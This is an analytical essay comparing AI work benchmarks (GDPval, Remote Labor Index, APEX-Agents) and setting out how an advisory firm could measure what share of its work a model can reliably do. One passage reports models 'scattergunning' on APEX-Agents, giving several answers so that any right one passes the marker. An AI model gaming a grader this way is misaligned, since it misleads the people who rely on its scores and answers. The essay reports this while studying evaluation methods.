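*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of computer-based work in 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within them, the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other members of the occupation grade a model by comparing its output with a professional's, without being told which is which.

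The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists mostly of projects that freelancers had already done for clients. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork an average of $41 for each piece of past work. The projects include ring designs, advertising videos and floor plans. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

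The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of professional work. When Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported on the new benchmark in June, the best score was 4.17%. Scale AI's official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has since added a score of 15.8%.

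APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tests and training data for AI. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on invented client projects (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). The emails, spreadsheets and drafts they produced became the files that a model has to work with, an average of 166 per project. The experts then wrote tasks, each with a list of criteria that a separate model uses to mark the answers. In September 2026 Mercor replaced this test with a revised version, described in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026).

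| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects | 240 tasks |
| Who chose the tasks | Professionals, for occupations that OpenAI picked from US wage data | Freelancers and researchers, mainly from Upwork's categories of work | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, within invented projects |
| What the model gets | A full request and any files it needs | A brief and the input files | A short request and many files, most of them irrelevant |
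| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | About 2 hours |
| Who grades | Professionals, comparing blind | Three trained evaluators, by majority | A language model |
| What counts as success | As good as a professional's output, or better | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | Meets every criterion |
| Latest top score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |

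The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with a later model in September 2026, doesn't include a GDPval score. The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which also reports a score of 88.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the public GDPval tasks. Mercor ran that test itself and doesn't describe the grading there, so the 88.3% may not be comparable with OpenAI's figure.

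The RLI score of 15.8%, first reported as 16.1% (Import AI, 2026), is a rough estimate. It represents 38 successes in 240 projects, so the rate on similar projects could easily be anywhere from 11% to 21%.

### Why the pass rates differ

GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI, so differences between the models tested don't explain most of the gap between scores on the two tests.

Part of it could come from what graders count as success. On GDPval, a model only has to match one professional's output, even if a client would have rejected both. Two expert graders also give the same verdict on a pair only 71% of the time, and this disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose a model's output is worse than the professional's in 90% of comparisons, but graders pick the wrong one a fifth of the time. The model will win 26% of the comparisons instead of 10%. The same errors lower the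 score of a model that is usually better than the professional.

GDPval graders also reward appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best score in the original study at 47.6%, stood out for formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the pages it produced. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also asked for correct content, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

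RLI evaluators are less likely to be misled by appearance because they open the files. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses this case to explain why an automated judge failed. The judge gave accurate pass rates for the older models used to calibrate it, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8%, while people passed 8.3%. A less careful grader can therefore more than double a model's score for the same work.

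Even so, strictness probably explains less of the gap than the kind of work does. GDPval and the RLI both compare a model's output with a professional's. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the RLI is mostly multimedia, which models are worse at. Standard design programs such as Photoshop also don't run on the Linux computers that the RLI testers provided. A tax adviser who wants help with memos can learn very little from a 15.8% pass rate on mostly multimedia work. Report writing was one of the few areas where the first agents tested on the RLI had some success.

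RLI projects also have more parts that must fit together. Scale AI found that 36% of early agents' failed projects were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. If a project has six parts and a model has an 85% chance of getting each one right, it has a 38% chance of getting them all right. Most APEX-Agents tasks don't have this problem. In the original version, 422 of the 480 tasks required only a written message, and one asked for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places.

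The Center for AI Safety found that pass rates on RLI projects did not fall as the human time rose. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. This is weak evidence against using task length to predict success outside software, because GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 projects. Splitting the projects into four groups by length leaves about four successes in each, too few to reveal anything but a steep trend.

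### Missing context and uncommitted answers

GDPval's prompts supply all the context a model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less of it. APEX-Agents 1.1 is more realistic in this respect, because the model has to look through emails and old documents for the client's or firm's preferences. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications on 93% of runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them on only about 15%, even though they were told that useful information might be there. Those two did much better on the runs where they searched.

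Of the three tests, this one is closest to BCG's brand case, in which the decisive facts were in the interview notes. A firm that knew which messages mattered could reduce such failures by telling the model to read them. But in real advisory work, the missing fact may not be in any file. A consultant can call the client and ask, while a model taking any of these tests gets one request and must answer it.

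The first version of APEX-Agents also rewarded models for hedging. Markers checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model could give several answers and pass if one was right. Mercor noticed this in July 2026 and called it "scattergunning". Three different valuations are of little use to a client who asked for one. Version 1.1 scores such answers zero. Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging can be reasonable when a request is ambiguous, so they also had experts revise the tasks until each had one clearly correct answer.

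That revision raised scores overall, so it is hard to track progress across the two versions. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that the leading model passed 43.5% of the original tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test at its launch with 68.6%. Some of the 25-point difference comes from clearer tasks, but nobody has published how much.

Firms may not get the leaderboard's results with their own setup either. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), an independent study of the tools that agents use, ran APEX-Agents tasks with each model's default reasoning effort. Mercor uses the maximum, so the study treats its scores and Mercor's as not directly comparable.

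In legal work, a model's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. On Mercor's leaderboards, Gemini 4 Argon passes 82.4% of APEX-Agents tasks but scores only 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks graded on finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts. Only a third of the APEX-Agents tasks are legal, but even if Argon passed every banking and consulting task, it must have passed at least 47% of the legal ones to reach 82.4% overall. A law firm could conclude that the model can do most of its work or little of it, depending on which score it read.

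### Why a score is not a share of work

A pass rate is the average probability of success across task instances. It differs from the share of work inside the frontier, which is the fraction of task instances on which the probability of success reaches the firm's threshold. A model with a 70% chance of success on every task has a pass rate of 70%, but all of the tasks are inside its frontier if the threshold is 70% or lower, and none are if it is higher.

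Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every task, which helps show how reliably a model can do it. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in that study, had an average pass rate of 24.0%. It passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times. The 13.4% is more relevant to a firm that needs reliable work, though it slightly overstates reliability, because a model with an 80% chance of success on a task would pass all eight runs about 17% of the time. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model at launch and passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its runs.

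Running every task many times would still not show what share of advisory work a model can do, because the testers did not draw their tasks at random from such work. They needed tasks that a grader could mark and that a model could do without outside help. For the RLI, Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and dropped 21 as unsuitable, and the final projects cover 23. They excluded work that involves talking to a client and work whose results take time to appear. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people.

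These exclusions are sensible because a test has to be markable, but they remove much of what advisers do. Advice often depends on conversations with the client and on confidential facts, and its results may take years to appear. Those features also make advice hard to verify, so the tests provide the least information about the work for which a firm most needs it. Assessors that learn from benchmark results, such as those built with ADeLe, have the same gap.

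It is unclear whether the selection makes the scores too high or too low. Work that is hard to mark may also be hard for models, as Karpathy's account of training suggests, and leaving it out would raise the scores. But the testers also removed easy work, which would lower them. GDPval's reviewers screened out tasks that seemed to take about five minutes, which would exclude many routine emails to clients. The experts who wrote the original APEX-Agents tasks tried them on leading models and revised them to be harder, as the BCG researchers did with the brand case until GPT-4 failed it. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work.

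The tests also weight tasks in a way no firm would choose. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, however many people work in it, and APEX-Agents 1.1 has 80 for each profession. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of a tax firm's routine filings and 30% of its complex opinions. It would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. If filings are 90% of the firm's jobs, the model succeeds on 84% of jobs. If opinions bring in 60% of the fees, the jobs it gets right account for only 54% of them. Correcting the weights requires a record of what the firm actually does.

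The RLI reports the dollar value of the projects a model completes. This is useful because the average project cost $633 and the median only $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total value. But the prices cover only the projects the researchers kept, so they don't measure the value of the excluded work.

### How much of a consultant's work the tests reach

In a November 2026 essay, Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who predict the collapse of consulting misunderstand what clients pay for. Moshtagi was a senior associate at the consulting firm PwC, and Kapoor co-wrote the Princeton study of agents' reliability. They divide the value of consulting into five parts, which the table compares with the three tests.

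| Source of value | What the consultant provides | Do the tests reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Research, financial models, reports | Yes, this is most of what they measure |
| Judgment | Deciding what to ask, interpreting evidence, recommending an action | In part |
| Coordination | Getting managers to agree and managing the change | No |
| Credibility | A reputation that gives the recommendation weight | No |
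| Accountability | A reputation, and sometimes fees, at stake if it goes wrong | No |

The tests measure some judgment, because a model has to decide which evidence matters. One APEX-Agents task is to work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. But somebody has already decided that the company needs to know this. A consultant might have found that the company should fix its old software before training people.

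Strategic judgment, such as whether to buy a competitor or enter a new country, is even harder to test. Moshtagi and Kapoor argue that it is hard to train a model to make such decisions because there is usually no clear right answer and the outcome also depends on competitors, the economy and how well the company carries out the plan. Testing is hard for the same reasons. Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents accepts only tasks with one correct answer, so it excludes decisions on which good advisers would reasonably disagree.

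Moshtagi and Kapoor also argue that consulting firms have an advantage in strategic judgment because they see so many cases. McKinsey, for instance, advised on nearly 2,500 mergers and acquisitions between 2013 and 2017. This argument is less convincing, because if it is hard to tell whether advice was good, a firm could give it 2,500 times and learn little about which advice works. Its experience is probably more useful for spotting what goes wrong during a merger, which people can see at the time. Moshtagi and Kapoor acknowledge that firms struggle to judge their own advice, and that AI has shown some strategic ability in business simulations and forecasting tournaments.

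Coordination, credibility and accountability may not belong on either side of the frontier. A model can draft an email asking two managers to meet, and a grader could mark it, but no draft can give the model McKinsey's reputation or make it repay part of a fee, as Deloitte did in Australia. These three factors limit how much of a consulting firm's income AI could replace. They don't affect whether a particular memo is right, so a partner deciding which memos to check can ignore them.

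The tests also seem to cover only part of the job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent an average of 47% of their time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. They spent the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. Mercor used the descriptions of core activities to design its tasks, so even a perfect score would leave more than half of the working week untested. Some of the other work, such as administration, may be easy to hand over to AI, but the test doesn't measure that.

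### Whether better scores forecast better work

A score can be a poor measure of how much work a model can do and still be a good guide to whether models are improving. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. They think models with high scores would change professional jobs by letting people delegate more tasks, much as programmers do now, without replacing whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety makes a stronger claim, that the RLI trend "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing.

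The best evidence for this view is that scores have risen together on tests with different tasks and graders. The top score on GDPval rose from 47.6% in the 2025 study to 84.9% with GPT-5.5. On the RLI it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, and on the original APEX-Agents it rose from 24.0% to 43.5%. Improvement that depended on the quirks of one test would be unlikely to appear on all three, so at least some of the gains probably carry over to untested work.

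Part of the gain on the RLI came from how the researchers ran the models, not from better models. Early agents had one hour and a budget of $30 for each project. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), and a second agent to criticise the work. The improvement is still real, because a firm could copy this arrangement.

A simple economic argument also supports expecting gains at work. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and graders needed a little over an hour for each comparison. Suppose a model succeeds 85% of the time, and an adviser can catch every failure in an hour and redoes the failed tasks herself. Her average time per task falls from seven hours to about two. Patwardhan and colleagues also find potential savings when experts try the model first and fix what it gets wrong. But the GDPval graders had a professional's version to compare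 with. An adviser would not, and if checking took her five hours, she would save less than one.

Direct evidence from workplaces is weaker. METR's first experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Its second suggests that AI later sped them up, as improving scores on coding tests would predict, but the result is too uncertain to confirm this. Experts had expected a large speedup in the first experiment, which shows that such forecasts can be wrong.

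Scores could also rise faster than usefulness if developers train models on tasks that resemble the tests. Mercor sells more than 50,000 tasks for training, written by experts like those who write its tests. Five leading models score between 86% and 88% on GDPval's public tasks but only 69% to 76% on 132 new tasks that Mercor has added. The new tasks may be harder, and because there are so few, some of the variation between models is chance. But if training on similar material explains part of the drop, the public scores overstate how well these models would do on a firm's own work.

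The scores themselves are also hard to forecast. In June 2026, when the best RLI score was 4.17%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who helped develop the test, told *Human Resources Director* that she didn't expect "a rapid jump". The next month, the best score almost quadrupled. A firm that had ruled out AI for a kind of work in June would have had good reason to try it again in July, though it could not have learned from the new score which of its tasks AI could now do.

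## How to estimate the share of advisory work on each side

Published tests don't show what share of advisory work a model can do, because nobody drew their tasks at random from such work. A firm could estimate the share for its own work by drawing past tasks from its records, running the model on them and having experts check the results. About 400 tasks would be enough for a useful estimate if the experts made no mistakes. But experts who pass some defective work can make a true success rate of 60% look like 70%, so the firm also has to measure how often the experts are wrong.

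### What the share is

The share is the weighted fraction of task instances, drawn from real engagements, on which a named model and setup reach the threshold. The setup includes the prompt, the tools and the files the model receives. If task i has weight wᵢ and success probability pᵢ, and the threshold is τ, then

share = (sum of wᵢ over tasks with pᵢ ≥ τ) / (sum of all wᵢ).

The meaning of the share depends on how the jobs are weighted. With equal weights, it is the proportion of jobs the firm could hand over. Weighting by hours gives the proportion of labour those jobs represent, and weighting by stakes gives the proportion of possible damage that lies in work the model does reliably. This table describes an invented tax firm.

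| Kind of work | Tasks a year | Hours each | Loss if wrong | Inside the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filings | 40,000 | 1 | $1,000 | 90% |
| Memos | 9,000 | 8 | $20,000 | 60% |
| Formal opinions | 1,000 | 60 | $1 million | 20% |

The model can do 83% of this firm's tasks, but those tasks take up only 53% of the hours and carry 28% of the possible losses. All three figures are correct, so people could quote whichever one supports their view of the model. The firm should therefore decide how to weight the tasks before it sees any results, or report all three figures. If it doesn't know what a mistake would cost, the sum at issue for the client is a reasonable substitute.

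### The nearest existing estimate

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt at something like this. Its survey covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks drawn from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Five of 41 models attempted each instance. People with experience of the work then rated every response from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it.

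The raters found 60% of responses usable without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The pass rate therefore fell by more than half from the loosest standard to the strictest. The models' responses were usable without edits 55.6% of the time in business and financial work and 49.8% of the time in legal work.

The 49.8% figure is a pass rate averaged over strong and weak models, not the share of a law firm's work that a model can do. The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by less than 10%. They took at most two instances of each task, so a task that lawyers do every day counts about as much as one they do once a year. Each request had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words.

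Their data suggest that weighting by hours may matter less than it does for the invented tax firm. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long, and legal work showed no clear decline.

### Drawing the tasks

The firm should draw its sample of tasks from records it made for other reasons, such as timesheets, invoices and its document system, because partners asked to nominate tasks would probably remember the interesting ones. The firm also needs a written rule for what counts as one task, because splitting a project into smaller pieces can change the estimated share. It could count each piece of work that one person asked another to do as one task. For each task, it should give the model the files as they stood on the day of the request, since later documents may reveal the answer.

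A simple random draw of 400 tasks from the invented firm would include only about eight formal opinions, although opinions carry most of the risk. A stratified draw solves this by sampling each kind of work separately. Suppose the firm draws 150 filings, 130 memos and 120 opinions, then weights each group by its true share of the firm's work. If we knew for certain which side of the frontier each sampled task was on, the margins of error (95% confidence) would be as follows.

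| | Simple random draw | Stratified draw |
|---|---|---|
| Share by number of tasks | ±3.7 points | ±4.1 points |
| Share by possible loss | ±23 points | ±6 points |

After the draw, nobody should swap out a task because it looks unsuitable. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows how much selection can happen even when a study begins with real records. The study started with 4,356 electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a general physician asks a specialist for advice about a patient. Three physicians sampled these at random but kept only 149 that had enough detail and clinical significance. Specialists then had to approve each case unanimously, and the final test has ten cases from each of ten specialties.

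These choices suit a safety test, but the 100 cases no longer represent the hospital's consultations. To estimate a share, a study has to keep the vague and trivial requests too. If it must drop some, it should count the dropped requests by kind and treat them as unknown.

### Fixing the standard and checking the work

Before anyone runs the model, experts should write down what an acceptable answer to each task must contain and which mistakes would make it unacceptable. For example, Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 possible actions for their cases, such as ordering a particular test, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as an error, as does recommending one rated 3 or below. The most extreme ratings mark errors that could cause severe harm.

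Listing what an answer must include proved essential. The tested systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. A grader who looks only for false statements would miss most of them. The same is probably true of business advice, since a memo that omits a decisive interview can still be accurate in every sentence.

A loose standard can also hide serious mistakes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The adviser's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or nearly 5% of all encounters, though follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

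Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, so the firm should put every answer into the same template. Graders also need the client's files and enough time to verify each answer. A separate panel should recheck a random subset with no time limit. The firm can treat the panel's verdicts as correct and use them to measure how often the ordinary graders make mistakes.

### The model, the professional and both together

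The model-alone arm of the study is enough to estimate the share. A professional-alone arm measures the work the model would replace. A model that meets the standard on 70% of the tasks looks much better if professionals meet it on only 75% than if they always meet it. The third arm, in which professionals use the model, shows whether they correct its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues compared all three. They asked 101 physicians to handle six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians so that practice wouldn't favour one condition. Physicians did better when they could use AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than either the originals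 or GPT-5.4's.

An advisory firm may struggle to get people to work without AI. In METR's second experiment, developers had to list each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for AI. But they could still leave tasks off the list, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks that participants don't choose. The last option suits a firm that samples from past work, since the firm has already chosen the tasks. The firm should also count unfinished tasks in the group to which it assigned them, or the no-AI results will cover only the work that people were willing to do without AI.

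### How many tasks

If a model passes a fraction p of n independent tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or about 4.5 points. Halving the margin would take 1,600 tasks.

The formula understates the uncertainty when tasks are related. Ten tasks for one client may use the same confusing spreadsheet, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to allow for this. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

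If the 400 tasks come from 40 engagements, ten from each, and results within an engagement have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows from 4.5 to 7.5 points. With two tasks from each of 200 engagements, it would be only 4.9, so the firm should spread its sample across many engagements. The legal figure from Mertens and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its 600 ratings come from only about 120 instances. If the five models that attempted an instance tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as large as 9 points.

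Researchers often neglect such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. A reported margin of error of 4.5 points would then actually be between 7.5 and 11.

### Correcting for graders' mistakes

A larger sample doesn't fix mistakes in grading. Suppose graders pass 90% of sound work and 40% of defective work. If the model's true success rate is 60%, they will pass 0.9 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of its answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that reverses this calculation:

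true rate = (observed rate − share of defective work passed) / (share of sound work passed − share of defective work passed).

Here it gives (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 60%. If the true rate were 80%, these graders would pass 80% of the answers, because their two kinds of mistake would cancel out. Their pass rate overstates the model's performance when the true rate is below 80% and understates it when the true rate is higher. If the workers who rated the legal tasks for Mertens and colleagues had been this lenient, the 49.8% pass rate would mean only about 20% of the answers were sound.

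The correction doubles the margin of error, from 4.5 to 9 points, because it divides by 0.5, the gap between the graders' pass rates for sound and defective work. This happens even if the firm knows the graders' error rates exactly. If it has to estimate them from a limited number of rechecked answers, the margin grows further.

| 400 tasks, observed pass rate of 70% | Margin of error |
|---|---|
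| Perfect graders, unrelated tasks | ±4.5 points |
| Graders who pass 90% of sound and 40% of defective work, rates known exactly | ±9 points |
| The same graders, rates estimated from 100 sound and 100 defective answers | ±14 points |
| The same again, with ten tasks from each of 40 engagements | ±18 points |

Better verification is therefore worth paying for. If the firm knew that its graders passed 95% of sound work and only 10% of defective work, the margin would fall to about 5.6 points. The more lenient graders would need about 1,000 tasks to reach the same margin.

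An AI grader costs little, but its results need the same correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. In a check of 164 pairs, the model correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. If a firm had an equally accurate grader for memos and the true success rate were 60%, the margin of error on 400 tasks would be about 5.8 percentage points with known error rates. It would be about 8.3 points if the error rates were estimated from a check of 164 items.

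Some AI graders are much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines one that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found in a system for handling transactions. If such a grader reports no failures, the formula returns zero, and the firm learns nothing about the true failure rate until people check some of the work.

The correction can also mislead when the firm measures graders on one author's work and applies the result to another's. Suppose the true success rate is 70% for professionals and 60% for the model, but graders pass 40% of the professionals' defective memos and 60% of the model's because the model writes better. If the firm measured the graders only on professionals' memos, it would estimate the professionals' rate correctly but put the model's at 76%, and so choose the worse author.

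In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions. For one AI judge, the gap between the pass rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 with one model and only 0.09 with the other. Applying the judge's error rates from one model to both could make the better model look worse, with a margin of error small enough to seem conclusive. A firm therefore has to measure its graders' error rates separately for each arm of the study.

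### How many runs

Estimating the share takes repeated runs of each task, because it depends on whether each task's success probability reaches the threshold. A single run of each task is enough to estimate the pass rate. A task with an 80% chance of success passes five runs out of five 33% of the time, and five passes are strong evidence only that the chance is above 55%. To show with 95% confidence that one task's chance of success is above 90%, the firm would need 29 passes in a row. For 99%, it would need 299.

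Counting the tasks that the model passes on every run is a poor substitute because the result depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model has a success probability of 99% on half of a firm's tasks, 80% on a fifth of them and 10% on the rest. The share of tasks above a 90% threshold is 50%, but the model would pass 54% of the tasks on all five runs, or 47% on all ten.

Analysing all the tasks together works better. The firm can count how many tasks passed no runs, one run, two runs and so on, then use those counts to fit a curve describing how success probabilities are spread across its tasks. The area under the curve above the threshold estimates the share of tasks on that side, even though the firm can't say for certain which side a particular task is on. This works reasonably well for a threshold of 80%. At 99%, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and no affordable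 study is likely to settle it.

Grading errors distort the results even more when each task is run several times. If graders pass 90% of sound work and their mistakes are independent, a model that never fails will get five passes out of five only 59% of the time. If graders overlook the same defect on every run, the model can look perfectly reliable on a task it always fails. The panel with no time limit should therefore grade the repeated runs.

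Adding tasks also improves the precision of the pass rate more than repeating runs does. In an example by Miller, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each task twice reduces the variance by a third. Doubling the number of tasks instead would halve it, with the same amount of grading. A sensible compromise would be to run a random 100 of the 400 tasks five times each and the rest once.

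The firm should use the model's normal settings throughout. Miller advises against reducing the randomness in a model's answers just to make a test less noisy, because this can change the results. Even when Rabanser and colleagues minimized the randomness where they could, many agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

### Forecasts before the first run

The same 400 tasks can show whether anyone can predict a model's failures. Before the first run, experts, a trained assessor and the model would each record a probability of success for every task. The firm would seal these forecasts until grading was finished. Half of the experts could see only the request, while the other half could also see the files, to test whether experts can judge a task's difficulty without reading the files.

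The firm would score the forecasts by AUROC, which measures ranking, and by the Brier score, which also reflects calibration. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% for every task has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. If a forecaster instead correctly divides the tasks into a group with an 80% success rate and a group with a 30% success rate, and states those probabilities, her AUROC is 0.75 and her Brier score is 0.18.

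The firm should also calculate AUROC within each kind of work, because mixing easy and hard work raises the overall score. Suppose the last column of the invented tax firm's table gave the model's success rates. Someone who knew only those three rates would have an AUROC of 0.82 on the stratified sample, but couldn't tell which of two opinions was more likely to fail. An AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05 with all 400 tasks, but about 0.12 with only the 120 opinions.

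Grading errors make good forecasters look worse than they are. If graders pass 90% of sound work and 40% of defective work, and the model's true success rate is 60%, a forecaster with a true AUROC of 0.80 will measure as only 0.67. Even a forecaster who is always right will score only 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues saw a related effect in their airline test. When they removed the faulty tasks, the agents' measured calibration improved noticeably, because the test no longer marked confident, correct answers as mistakes.

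### The same answer in plain and polished wording

A second experiment would measure how much good writing influences graders. The brand memos collected by Dell'Acqua and colleagues can't show this, because GPT-4 may have changed both the wording and which participants made mistakes.

To isolate the effect of wording, the firm could take 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers and prepare a plain and a polished version of each. An expert would check that both versions made the same claims with the same degree of certainty. The firm would send each answer to two graders, assigned at random to see only the plain or only the polished version. The results might look like these invented ones.

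| Share of answers passed | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 92% |
| Incorrect answers | 30% | 48% |

In this example, polishing raises the pass rate for incorrect answers by 18 points and for correct answers by 7. It makes graders more lenient and also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since the gap between the pass rates falls from 55 points to 44. If both rates had risen equally, the graders would only have become more lenient.

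With 200 gradings in each cell, the 18-point effect has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the experiment would detect it easily. The 11-point fall in the gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the firm would need more answers to be confident it was real. The experiment would also provide the graders' error rates for polished text, which the firm needs to correct the model's pass rate.

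### Confidential files and unrecorded work

Some clients will refuse to have their documents in a study, even if the firm runs the model and the grading on its own systems and publishes only the totals. If they withhold 20% of the tasks and the model passes 70% of the rest, its overall pass rate is between 56% (if it would have failed every withheld task) and 76% (if it would have passed them all).

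Wu and colleagues instead rewrote their cases, changing details such as ages and test results so that nobody could identify a patient. They could then publish some of the cases, but rewriting can change how hard a task is. The specialists asked for minor changes, including adding missing details, to 61% of the cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra information may have improved everyone's scores. A firm could measure the effect of rewriting by running the model on the original and rewritten versions of a few tasks.

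Advice given in a corridor or on the phone may leave no record. Much of what Moshtagi and Kapoor call coordination, such as winning over managers who will lose from a decision, probably happens this way. The firm could ask staff to keep diaries for two randomly chosen weeks, then compare the diaries with the official records. If recorded tasks took up 60% of working hours and the model could do 53% of those hours, the study would have shown that the model can do 32% of all working hours. The firm should report both percentages.

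### Work without an agreed answer

If experts disagree about whether a client should buy a competitor, no grading procedure can produce a single correct verdict.

The firm can still measure the disagreement. Suppose three experts grade each answer independently. All three pass 55% of the answers, all three fail 25%, and they split on the other 20%. The pass rate is then between 55% and 75%, depending on how the firm treats the disputed answers. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions they rated as appropriate or inappropriate. Strategy consultants would probably agree less often.

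Experts who disagree on the best decision may still agree on what makes advice unacceptable. They can check whether the figures are right, whether the memo deals with the awkward facts in the files and whether the recommendation follows from the analysis. A memo that fails any of these checks is defective whichever decision is best, but one that passes them all could still recommend a bad acquisition. The share of memos that pass is therefore an upper limit on the model's success rate for this kind of work.

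### Cost and new models

The compromise above, with five runs on 100 tasks and one on 300, produces 800 answers. If an expert takes an hour to check each answer, at $500 an hour, the grading costs $400,000. Using an AI grader, with human checks on 200 answers, would reduce the cost to about $100,000 but widen the margin. Using an AI grader is more realistic when the standard is specific. Wu and colleagues' AI grader worked from their list of rated actions and agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

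The professional-alone arm could cost much more. Redoing all 400 tasks in the invented tax firm's stratified sample would take about 8,400 hours, or $4.2 million. The firm could instead use the original work in its files. The professionals who did that work could phone the client, which gives them an advantage over the model, but the firm would also work that way without AI. The firm could then pay for new work only in the arm that combines professionals and the model, and only on a subset of tasks.

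The model may also be out of date before the results appear. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the journal version of their study came out in 2026. Mertens and colleagues found that the success rates of leading models rose by 8 to 10 points a year. A year-old estimate could therefore be off by about twice the 4.5-point sampling margin.

Most of the expensive preparation can be reused, however. The firm can keep the tasks and written standards, run each new model on the same tasks, and grade only the new answers. Using the same tasks also makes comparisons between models more precise. If two models have similar pass rates and their results correlate at 0.5, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates falls from about 6.3 percentage points to 4.5.

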